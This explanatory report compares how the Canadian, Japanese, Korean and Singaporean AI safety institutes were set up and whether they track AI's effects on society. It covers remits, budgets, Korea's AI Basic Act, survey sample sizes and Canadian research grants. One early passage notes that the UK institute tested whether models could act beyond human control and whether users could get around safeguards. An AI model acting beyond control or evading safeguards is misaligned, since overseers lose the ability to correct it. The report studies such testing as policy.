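# Canadian, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes and the monitoring of AI's effects on society

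## What is an AI safety institute, and what would count as monitoring AI's effects on society?

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly funded body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI, usually without power to regulate. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the agents that companies build on them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed, including those of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. An institute's remit is the set of tasks given to it by a law, a cabinet decision, a funding agreement or an official statement. The remits of these four institutes all go beyond testing models and mention society, public trust or harm to the public, but that doesn't show whether any of them tracks AI's effects on a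 whole population year after year, as a statistics office tracks unemployment.

### Where the institutes came from

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of an AI safety institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The taskforce was renamed in September and later became the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its own institute at the same time. TIME reported a year later that both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. By that autumn, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or similar body: the UK, the US,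 Japan, the European Union, France, Canada and Singapore, but not yet Korea.

These bodies differ in many ways, including funding. The British institute has about £100 million until 2030, the American one had $10 million for 2024/25, and Canada's has C$50 million. Araujo and colleagues find a common pattern in the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave. All three sit inside government, rely on technical expertise, concentrate on the safety of advanced systems and lack regulatory powers. Their central activity is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what an AI model or system does, before or after its release. The UK institute's early evaluations checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. They also checked whether users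 could get around the safeguards. These evaluations examined the models themselves and did not measure how many people the models had harmed.

Araujo and colleagues offer a case for staying that narrow. AI will affect every sector, they argue, so the agencies responsible for each sector are better placed to deal with the consequences, while a small specialist body keeps up with models that change faster than most policy fields. On that view, a labour ministry or an election authority would count lost jobs or misled voters, not an AI safety institute. The same brief notes that some analysts think the institutes specialise too much and may neglect fairness and bias. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley is compatible with either view. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also listed disinformation among the risks that frontier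 AI may amplify.

### The international network

All four institutes belong to an international network. The UK government published the network's founding text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the European Union met for the second AI summit. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network at the same summit. Germany and Italy had signed the statement, but Kenya took the last place in the network that September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members that met in San Francisco in November were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list was the same in July 2026.

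The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members in its mission statement as technical organisations that help "governments and society understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems". The members set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practices for testing them, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Society is an audience for the findings, but measuring AI's effects on it is not one of the four priorities.

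Synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, is the closest item on the network's agenda to a social question. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* on the San Francisco launch listed more than $11 million for research on it and the results of a first joint test of models. Canada and Australia jointly lead the work on synthetic content, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister in charge of AI.

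In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses "measurement" to refer to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI", not its effects on society. The network's first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, is also about testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), keep results comparable, bring out a model's best performance, and log what they did. The members plan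 to turn next to AI agents.

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigned it to work on voluntary standards and demonstrable national-security risks, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical ones. By November 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

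### Testing, studying and monitoring

A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that passes for a real person. The Canadian AI Safety Institute names impersonation and fraud among the risks of synthetic content. A public body concerned about these risks could test a tool, run a study or start a survey, and it would learn something different from each.

Testing a detector is the most technical of these. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists deepfake detection among the subjects of 13 projects that Canada's institute has started through the National Research Council, the federal research agency. In a typical test, engineers run the detector on a mix of genuine and fake clips and count its misses and false alarms. If a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, but only one clip in a thousand in circulation is fake, about 98 of every 100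 clips it flags will be genuine. So even the detector's practical worth depends on how common deepfakes are, which the test does not measure.

In a one-off study of people, researchers might show 1,000 volunteers a mixture of real and fake clips of a politician, give a randomly chosen half a short warning beforehand, and compare how often each group falls for the fakes. Because the groups were chosen at random, the researchers can attribute a difference between them to the warning, which a survey rarely allows. But the volunteers know they are in a study, and the result applies only to those clips in that year, so it might not hold for better fakes a year later.

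In a yearly survey, a statistics office would ask a new random sample of adults whether, in the past twelve months, anyone had used a faked voice or video to get money or personal information from them. After several years, the answers would show whether the share saying yes was rising, and in which age groups. People who never discovered the deception would answer no, and others would blame a deepfake for an ordinary scam. If this bias stayed constant, it would distort the trend less than the level, but growing public awareness of deepfakes could raise the reported share even if such scams had not become more common. Still, only the survey tracks an effect on society, meaning a change in a population, an economy or an institution caused by AI in use.

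### A test for sustained monitoring

A good survey question is only a start. Work counts as sustained monitoring if it meets four conditions:

1. It measures an effect on society, as distinct from a property of one model.
2. It repeats on a schedule, with the same measure each time.
3. Its results are public.
4. It has a named owner, and money that outlasts a single project.

This is a working test for comparing the four institutes, and it does not come from any statute or official standard. Requiring the same measure each time excludes a good deal of honest work. If a survey question refers to "AI-generated content" one year and "deepfakes" the next, the change in wording alone could explain a difference in the answers.

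Publication and ownership are on the list because official work can stop. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American center no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and by November, ABC News reported, it had no permanent leader. The center still produced some work. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on the center's draft guidance. (NIST is the standards agency to which the center belongs, and "SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) But the guidance covered how to evaluate AI, and people who followed the center's reports still had no new results to compare with the earlier ones.

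A looser test would also count incident databases, literature reviews and annual reports, but an institute could then pass without anyone having measured the same thing twice. Incident databases have the strongest case for inclusion. They collect reports of harm, often from the press, and can pick up a new type of fraud before any survey includes a question about it. But the count depends on reporters' interest as well as on the harm, and it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many people encountered a deepfake and lost nothing. Literature reviews compile other people's measurements, made at whatever dates and with whatever questions those people chose. Annual reports mainly list what the institute did.

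The strict version is hard for new institutes to meet. Canada created its institute in November 2024, so a yearly survey could have reached two waves, or at most three, by the end of 2026 (a wave is one round of a repeated survey). It seems fair to give an institute credit for a first wave if it has a fixed questionnaire, a public date for the next wave and a budget for both, even though a first wave cannot show change.

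### How large a survey would have to be

Even a simple measure takes a large sample. Suppose that 10% of adults rely on chatbots for information about voting, and that by the next wave the true share has risen to 12%. How many people does each wave need if the survey is to detect the rise? The usual approximation for comparing two shares is:

n = 7.84 × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

Here n is the number of people in each wave, and p1 and p2 are the shares in the first and second waves. The term in square brackets measures the random variation from surveying a sample instead of everyone. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from choosing a 5% significance level, which means the survey would signal a change 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which means the survey would detect the rise 80% of the time if it is real.

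With the numbers in place, the brackets come to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88, which is 0.1956, and the difference of 0.02 squared is 0.0004:

n = 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,834

So each wave needs about 3,830 people. With 1,000 people per wave, a common size for an opinion poll, the chance of detecting the same rise falls to about 30%. Smaller changes require far more people because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take roughly 14,700 people per wave. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, with different people in each wave. Surveys usually weight their answers to correct for groups that respond less, and if weighting increased the variance by half, each wave would need about 5,750 people.

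A single survey wave cannot show a trend, however large it is. A wave of 3,830 people that put the share at 12% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it would estimate the level on that date fairly well. But it could not show whether the share had risen from 10%, fallen from 14% or stayed flat. Asking people what they did a year earlier is a poor solution because memories of small habits are unreliable. A second wave with the same question would measure the change, but its timing matters. People look for voting information mostly when there is a vote, so a rise between a quiet year and an election year might be gone by the next wave.

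## What were the four institutes set up to do?

A public body rarely runs a survey of that size year after year unless somebody tells it to and pays for it. Any such instruction to the four institutes should appear in their founding documents, which are of very different kinds. The Government of Canada announced its institute in a press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which handles more than half of the institute's money, issued a statement the same day (CIFAR, 2024). Ten Japanese ministries and agencies set up Japan's institute together with five public bodies. The institute described its tasks a year later in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025) and again in slides (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

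Korea's institute opened with a ceremony, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens in Pangyo*, and was written into law later. The OECD, which keeps a database of national AI policies, describes it as a body for protecting people from AI risks. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for the digital economy, gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. The centre announced this in a two-line notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

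| | Canada | Japan | Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 November 2024 | February 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 22 May 2024, in a centre launched in 2022 |
| Host | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
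| Legal basis | Federal budget of 2024 and agreements with two research bodies | Joint decision of ministries and public bodies | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Designation by IMDA |
| Starting money | C$50 million over five years | No figure in the first status report | No figure in the report of the opening | S$50 million from October 2022, for the whole centre |
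| Powers over companies | None named | None named | None named at the opening | None named |
| Wording on society, trust or harm | Government of Canada: "potentially harmful impacts", "building trust in the technology"; CIFAR: "societal, technical and ethical challenges" | Japan AI Safety Institute: "societal risks"; from 2026 also "Social Impact" | OECD: "citizens' lives, bodies and property" | Digital Trust Centre: failures "affecting society, national security, and public safety"; "safeguard public trust" |

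### Hosts, money and powers

Canada's C$50 million was part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. The Government of Canada divided the institute's research into two streams. In one, CIFAR funds Canadian and foreign researchers under a contribution agreement, a contract for federal grant money. In the other, the National Research Council works on government priorities, such as cybersecurity, and on projects with other countries' institutes. CIFAR received C$27 million, or 54% of the C$50 million. Spread evenly over five years, that would be C$5.4 million a year. A scientific committee guides the CIFAR stream, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three national AI institutes in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto.

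Research grants work well for studying new questions but poorly for repeating old ones, because a team publishes its results and moves on, and nobody has to put the same question to a new sample the next year. The industry department kept an office to oversee the research agenda, so it could have commissioned a repeated survey with some of the remaining C$23 million. But that money presumably also had to pay for the National Research Council's projects and the international work.

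Japan's institute has a more complicated structure. Its secretariat sits in IPA (the Innovation Platform Agency in the 2026 slides), a public agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council under the Cabinet Office decides government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director decides on projects. About 30 people worked at the institute in January 2025, some of them part-time. The institute complained that its many layers made it hard to act quickly, and that limits on civil servants' terms of employment made it hard to recruit.

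By July 2026, twelve ministries and agencies were part of the Japan AI Safety Institute. The health and labour, agriculture, and transport ministries had joined, and two security bodies previously counted separately were now listed as one. The institute's three roles had not changed, although a labour ministry is an obvious partner for anyone who wants figures on AI and jobs. The institute was still meant to support the government with research and standards, act as Japan's hub for information on AI safety, and help build international agreement.

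Singapore's S$50 million funds a centre whose work extends beyond AI safety, so it is not directly comparable to Canada's C$50 million. In July 2021, well before any government had an AI safety institute, IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021) promised the money for "digital trust capabilities". IMDA shares the cost with the National Research Foundation, and the Digital Trust Centre has drawn on the grant since 1 October 2022. The centre's executive director described it as an investment over five years, so about a third of the period had passed when the centre took on AI safety. The grant also pays for research on privacy, help for companies that want to try out new technology, and the training of 100 specialists. The total does not show how much Singapore set aside for AI safety.

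The Korean institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to prevent or reduce the risks of using AI and to help Korean AI companies with risks "that hinder their global competitiveness", according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry of science held the opening ceremony, and 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to cooperate with the institute. Press coverage of the opening mentions neither a budget nor a host. *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, a Korean paper by Yoo, Noh and Cho, gives ETRI e-mail addresses for two of the institute's researchers, which suggests that the host is ETRI, a state-funded laboratory for electronics and telecommunications.

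In these launch documents, no government authorised its institute to inspect a company, demand its data or keep a product off the market. This limits monitoring as well as enforcement, because companies know how many people ask a chatbot for medical or voting advice, and how often. An institute without a right to those records has to rely on what companies choose to share, or ask the public. Singapore's arrangement comes closest to a regulator, because IMDA regulates telecommunications and the media (IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, 2022), but IMDA's role in the institute is to develop policy, represent Singapore abroad and help with the technical work.

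### Article 12 of Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea alone among the four gave its institute a basis in statute, and it did so after the institute had opened. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passed in Plenary Session* reported, a month after the ceremony. The law dates from 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later, on 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause, in the English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines two aims. The Act is to "protect human rights and dignity" and improve the quality of life, and it is to do so "while strengthening national competitiveness". (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

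Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the country's AI safety institute. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, summarises the institute's tasks as research on safety risks, risk analysis and cooperation. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* adds that the institute will oversee "safety and trust-related assessments". The OECD describes the purpose of this work as protecting people's lives, bodies and property.

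These tasks differ in how much of AI's effect on society they could cover. Analysing risks could cover quite a lot. It could include counting the people who lost money to a cloned voice, though it doesn't have to. Assessments are narrower, since each one looks at a particular system or the company that runs it. Cooperation could involve a statistics office or another country's institute, depending on who asks to cooperate.

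In the contents of the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), Article 12 comes right after Article 11, on a centre for AI policy, and well before the articles on companies' duties. Articles 31 and 32 cover transparency and safety, Article 35 covers impact assessments for "high-impact" AI, and Article 43 covers fines. High-impact AI systems are those that could greatly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields that the Act lists, including drinking water, medical devices, loan decisions and the grading of pupils. An impact assessment of a loan system could show that it treats some applicants unfairly, but not whether Korean households in general find it harder to borrow than they did before banks adopted AI.

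Before the Act took effect, ITIF, another Washington think tank, recommended in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the National Assembly amend Article 12. The amendment would have let the institute evaluate AI already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would have moved the institute's remit towards continuous observation, though a record of failures is closer to an incident database than to a survey.

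The statute gives Korea's institute some protection against changes in political priorities, which the other institutes lack. The US commerce secretary renamed the American institute and redirected its work with a public statement, but a Korean minister who wanted to drop the institute's tasks would face a legal obstacle. The protection is limited because the Act leaves it to the minister to establish, designate or operate the institute, and a law can keep an institute in existence without funding any particular survey.

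### What "society" and "trust" refer to

The four remits use similar words for different purposes. In Canada's case, the effects of AI on society appear mainly as a reason for creating the institute. The Government of Canada introduced it by citing the misuse of AI for disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. It described the institute's tasks as assessing risks, testing systems and writing guidance.

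In the Canadian documents, trust is largely a condition for adopting AI. CIFAR opened its statement with studies in which a lack of confidence in AI safety kept many Canadian businesses from using the technology, which reduced their productivity. It said the institute would build trust by dealing with "societal, technical and ethical challenges". Two weeks later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada used almost the same phrase in a briefing for the minister, but applied it to the government's whole strategy for responsible AI. For the institute, the department listed assessing risks from models, developing frameworks for evaluation, and the governance of synthetic content. CIFAR therefore read the institute's remit more broadly than the department did, and its reading mattered in practice because CIFAR chooses and funds research projects.

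Japan went further and included societal risks in its definition of AI safety. The definition is based on a "human-centric concept" and requires safety and fairness, to reduce "societal risks" from the use of AI, as well as privacy protection, security against attack, and transparency. According to a note, societal risks include physical, psychological and economic ones. A lost job or distress after a conversation with a chatbot could therefore count as a safety matter. The Japan AI Safety Institute also observed that AI's impact extends to "society, employment, culture, and much more".

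In the English version, one of the tasks of Japan's institute is "conducting surveys on AI safety". The translators evidently used "survey" to mean a study of a field, not a poll of the public. The same task appears as "conducting research on AI safety" in the preceding sentence and as "Investigating AI safety" in the 2026 slides, and several of the institute's early surveys were reports on American policy and on security threats.

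The Japan AI Safety Institute's slides also include a diagram that divides the institute's scope into social impact, governance, AI systems, contents and data. The institute says it sets this scope "flexibly" as debates abroad develop. It says it wants to build a framework that helps developers and users recognise the risks of AI and take measures against them. A hospital could use such a framework to check a diagnostic tool before buying it, but the government could not learn from it how many patients such tools had harmed.

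In Singapore, "digital trust" is a technical term. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes technologies that protect privacy, verify trust and give people and businesses confidence when they deal with one another online. A footnote in IMDA's 2022 launch announcement, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, lists the areas in which these technologies improve a system: privacy, accountability, identity, integrity, fairness, safety and compliance.

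Digital trust, in the Digital Trust Centre's sense, is a property that engineers build into a system and that someone else can check. For example, two banks may want to find out whether the same fraudster has opened accounts at both, but neither may show the other its customer list. A privacy-enhancing technology lets them compare the lists in a protected form, so that each learns only about the matches. The banks can then work together without having to rely on each other's discretion. A poll asking Singaporeans whether they trust AI measures public attitudes, which may not match how well a system is built. People may distrust a well-protected system, or trust a bad one because its responses are polite.

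As an AI safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre kept this approach and began with four areas of interest. Testing and evaluation covers methods for examining models. Safe design, development and deployment covers practices over a model's whole life. Content assurance deals with the risks of AI-generated content, for instance by marking it so that software can recognise it. Governance and policy is meant to inform Singapore's rules for AI with research. The centre warned that failures in large models could affect society and public safety, and it wanted to "safeguard public trust". But the projects it listed under that heading were technical, such as repairing unfair models or reducing the false information that language models make up.

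The Singapore AI Safety Institute's remit has since grown to include "Societal Impact Studies". The institute calls the effects of AI on "individuals, institutions, and broader societal structures" a key focus area, and mentions emotional dependency and cognitive offloading, which means leaving one's thinking to a machine. This is the most direct commitment to studying society in any of the four institutes' remits. The page describing this work uses the name that the international network adopted in December 2025, so its wording is more recent than the institute's four original areas.

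### Are these remits broader than the British and American ones?

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, made studying AI's effects on society part of the institute's work. The first of the institute's three core functions was to evaluate advanced AI systems, partly to "assess their societal impacts". Societal impacts were also one of four priorities for early testing, alongside misuse, the security of systems and loss of control. The paper listed these impacts as psychological effects, harm to privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. The institute is still often taken as the narrow, technical model, and its first evaluations fit that description.

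The British government also considered how to find these things out. Some evaluations might take place after a system's release and draw on "usage data and incident reporting". The institute might help to collect and share figures on how people use AI, and might support a way for academics and the public to report harm. Its possible research projects included a new kind of evaluation for "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society". None of the launch documents from Canada, Japan, Korea or Singapore contains anything as close to monitoring as this. The British definition of AI safety was also at least as wide as the Japanese one, covering physical, psychological, social and economic harm to anyone from an individual to the whole world.

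However, ministers allowed the institute to measure AI's effects on society without requiring it to. The institute "may" develop such evaluations, and its work on sharing information "could include" collecting usage figures. The paper also defines an evaluation as an assessment of "an AI system's safety-relevant properties". Under that definition, a study of manipulation could measure how persuasive a model is without measuring how many voters had changed their minds.

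The first American documents were more reserved. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the job of supporting standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute would also provide test environments where researchers could evaluate new risks and "address known impacts", which the department did not specify.

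A notice from the same week, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), went further. In it, the standards agency invited companies, universities and others to help create "a new measurement science" for trustworthy AI, and said AI was already having significant effects on society and every part of the economy. One of the consortium's nine tasks was to explore "the intersection of society and technology", including how people make sense of AI in different settings. The skills NIST sought included economic analysis and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities). An economist could have proposed a national panel study under that task. But the measurement science was meant to provide techniques and metrics for developing and using AI responsibly, and most of the other tasks concerned guidance, benchmarks and test environments.

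These four remits did not start out broader than the United Kingdom's, and it is doubtful that they started out broader than the American one. Japan's definition of safety is wider than anything in the American announcement, but Singapore's original four areas are not obviously wider than the consortium's nine tasks. A difference emerged in 2025, when the American centre turned to national security and the British institute gave up work on bias. The difference is only partial, because the UK AI Security Institute still lists "Human Influence" and "Societal Resilience" among its research areas, and asks under the first how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy.

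### Naming a harm and ordering someone to measure it

A government can do anything from mentioning election interference to ordering someone to measure it. It may mention interference to explain why an institute is needed, as Canada's government did. It may make interference a research topic, which could lead to a single experiment with voters. Or it may instruct a named body to find out after every federal election what share of adults came across a faked recording of a candidate, and to publish the answer within six months. Only such an order would produce a series of figures or make it obvious when the body had failed to deliver.

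The four remits only mention AI's effects on society or name them as a topic. Canada's names harms and leaves the choice of projects largely to researchers. Japan's has the widest definition and lists tasks on guidance and standards. Korea's institute is meant to protect people through research, assessment and cooperation. Singapore's newer wording goes beyond a mention by making society a subject of study, but it specifies no measure and no date for repeating the study.

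A reasonable argument for leaving a remit open is that in 2024 it was hard to know which effects of AI would matter. Emotional dependency on chatbots, for example, appears in Singapore's current remit but in none of the four institutes' launch documents. A government that had settled on one question about deepfakes that year might have collected consistent data on the wrong subject. An institute can also do more than its remit requires, so the lack of an instruction to measure something does not prove that nobody measured it.

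The argument is a stronger objection to fixing the questions than to fixing the duty to ask them. A minister could set the responsible body, the budget and the reporting dates, and let specialists choose what to ask in the first wave and what to add in the second, as long as a core of questions stayed identical. Korea's legislators were clearly familiar with the general idea, because Article 38 of their AI Basic Act covers "fact-finding surveys, statistics, and indicators". That article is in the supplementary provisions, separate from Article 12, which covers the institute.

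## What has Canada's research programme on misinformation and social harms produced?

Canada's institute leaves most questions about society to researchers funded by CIFAR. Between June 2025 and March 2026, CIFAR announced 24 projects, over half of them technical. Seven deal fairly directly with misinformation, persuasion, trust or unfair treatment. These seven have produced one working tool, which tracks foreign propaganda, and several experiments whose first reports to CIFAR are due in 2027. Based on CIFAR's descriptions, none of the 24 projects will measure the same effect on the Canadian population year after year, though a survey experiment on repeated conversations with chatbots comes fairly close.

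### Who decides what to fund

Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, pays for the programme under a C$27 million agreement that runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. Its public record of the agreement lists the expected results: new knowledge, skills and infrastructure; cooperation between universities, business and government; "AI Safety knowledge resources" for policy makers; trained researchers; and the transfer of knowledge. The list doesn't include any repeated measurement.

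The government also influences which subjects are studied. At the launch, CIFAR (2024) undertook to support priorities identified by the institute. The call for social-science proposals, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, lists these priorities: synthetic content; alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions); the design and deployment of safer systems; the properties of complex AI systems and their "real-world impacts"; and the governance of risk. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also a guide, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The programme's directors ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, to keep the money for safety.

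CIFAR runs the competition within those limits. It appointed Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis as co-directors of the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, CAISI (CIFAR, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, 2024). Papernot works on computer security at the University of Toronto, and Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal. They chair a research council with nine other members (Brooks, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*, 2025). Six of the nine come from the three national AI institutes, and one, Joel Martin, is a senior official of the National Research Council. The council and outside experts together assessed the proposals for the social-science call.

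CIFAR describes the programme as independent. That seems fair for the choice of projects, since the published procedure gives ministers no vote. Régis was also free to tell The Canadian Press, in a June 2025 report carried by the radio station CKOM, that governments' shift from AI safety to AI adoption worried her. But the programme depends on one department for its C$27 million, and that department could decline to renew the agreement in 2029.

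The scoring rules matter more for monitoring than independence does. Assessors gave 35% of the marks for potential impact on society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' record and for feasibility, and 10% for a mix of disciplines. A proposal to repeat last year's survey on deepfake fraud word for word might do well on impact, but it would be unlikely to score well on originality. Project leaders also needed a faculty post at a Canadian university, so Statistics Canada could have joined a project but not led one.

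### Two kinds of grant

CIFAR's Catalyst grants pay for small, exploratory projects. In June 2025, ten projects received C$100,000 each for one year, and each could include up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The second kind of grant, Solution Networks, pays a team of up to six core members to build something that people outside the university can use. In November 2025, two teams received C$700,000 each over two years, one for work on courts and one for work on dialect bias (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). The twelve awards add up to C$2.4 million, which matches the programme's 2025 total in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

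Two more funding rounds followed early in 2026. Four alignment projects each received C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, as part of a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes them as work in game theory, statistics and physics. In March, eight social-science projects shared just over C$1 million, according to Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. CIFAR had expected to fund no more than six projects, with at most C$70,000 a year each for two years.

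The four rounds total roughly C$4.5 million, a sixth of the C$27 million, with almost a third of the agreement's term gone. The programme has other costs, including staff, meetings and computing. Davidson also credits it with a studio at Mila, the Montréal institute, that works on the risks of companion chatbots, and with a study of 11 leading models at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Still, a shortage of money probably does not explain the lack of a repeated survey. In June 2026 the federal government pledged a further C$50 million for the institute in its AI strategy (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

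The rules for the larger grants are a more likely explanation. In spring 2026 CIFAR invited proposals for up to three new teams, some of which would work on synthetic content. It would not consider proposals "whose primary goal is to drive new knowledge or understanding", according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers. A team that wanted to find out how many Canadians had received a call from a cloned voice would have had to present the count as a step towards a tool or practice that reduces the risk.

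### CIPHER and foreign influence operations

CIPHER (Countering Influence through Pattern Highlighting and Evolving Responses) has produced the most so far. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina lead the project. It was one of only two projects on misinformation among the first ten. The other protects knowledge graphs, the stores of linked facts behind some search tools and chatbots, from people who insert false entries.

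The tool is intended for civil society groups that work for democracy. University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain, CAIDAC, and the Canadian Institute* reports that these groups had asked for such a tool but lacked the expertise to build it. Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026) reports that the software scans foreign media sites for dubious claims and a human fact-checker then assesses the results. In February 2026, the software covered only Russian campaigns. McQuinn expected to add campaigns in Chinese and said the tool could also look at information from the United States.

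The Kyiv Independent reported that Cipher shows users where Russian disinformation is spreading online, including material from the past 24 hours, and which themes are on the rise. The newspaper traced the idea for the tool to McQuinn's work on a 2023 report about Russian efforts to weaken Canadian support for Ukraine. In October 2025, McQuinn, Taylor and Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland founded a company, also named Cipher. By June 2026 it was tracking foreign actors who promote separatism in Alberta (Cole, 2026, *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism*). The researchers do not seem to have published a paper on how many false claims the tool misses or how many true ones it flags.

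CIPHER processes new material every day, but it does not monitor AI's effects, because it uses AI to find propaganda whether a person or a machine wrote it. If Russian outlets hired more human writers, the tool would pick up more claims even though AI had changed nothing. McQuinn believes that AI has extended the reach of such campaigns, and he may well be right, but a count of claims cannot show how much of an increase is due to AI.

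The tool also tracks the supply of false claims but not their effect on readers. A simple count would give more weight to fifty articles that nobody in Canada opens than to one video that a million people watch and believe. The tool's coverage also keeps changing, so the total will jump when the team adds Chinese campaigns, even if foreign governments have not changed what they do. The researchers could avoid this by publishing a monthly count for a fixed list of sites. That would be a respectable measure of supply, though finding out what Canadians had seen would still require asking them.

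### Experiments on correction, persuasion and empathy

Four of the eight social-science projects develop frameworks or methods. Their topics are Indigenous communities' control over AI and data, voting rules that would let a community steer a model's behaviour, work aimed at giving models a better grasp of social norms, and how to certify AI for professional jobs. The other four projects run experiments with people. Davidson describes the experiments' designs but does not give sample sizes. The projects had to start by the end of March 2026, and CIFAR asks for a first report after a year.

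Jean-François Godbout of the Université de Montréal leads the project on false beliefs, with colleagues including the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand of Cornell University. They will test how well AI can correct factual misconceptions among English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians. In a typical experiment of this type, participants rate their confidence in a false claim from 0 to 100. Half then discuss the claim with a chatbot that presents evidence, while the other half talk to the chatbot about something else. Everyone then rates their confidence again. If confidence falls by 18 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, the conversation about the claim accounts for the 15-point difference.

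Running the experiment in both languages is useful because a model may argue less well in French or cite sources that people in Québec trust less. The team also plans to study whether an AI system should tailor its corrections to the way a person thinks, which is partly an ethical question because the same tailoring could make a false claim more convincing. The findings will go into teaching materials and open-source fact-checking tools such as Veracity. All this work concerns the remedy. A reduction of 15 points would be good news, but the government could not infer from it how many Canadians hold the belief or how many got it from an AI system.

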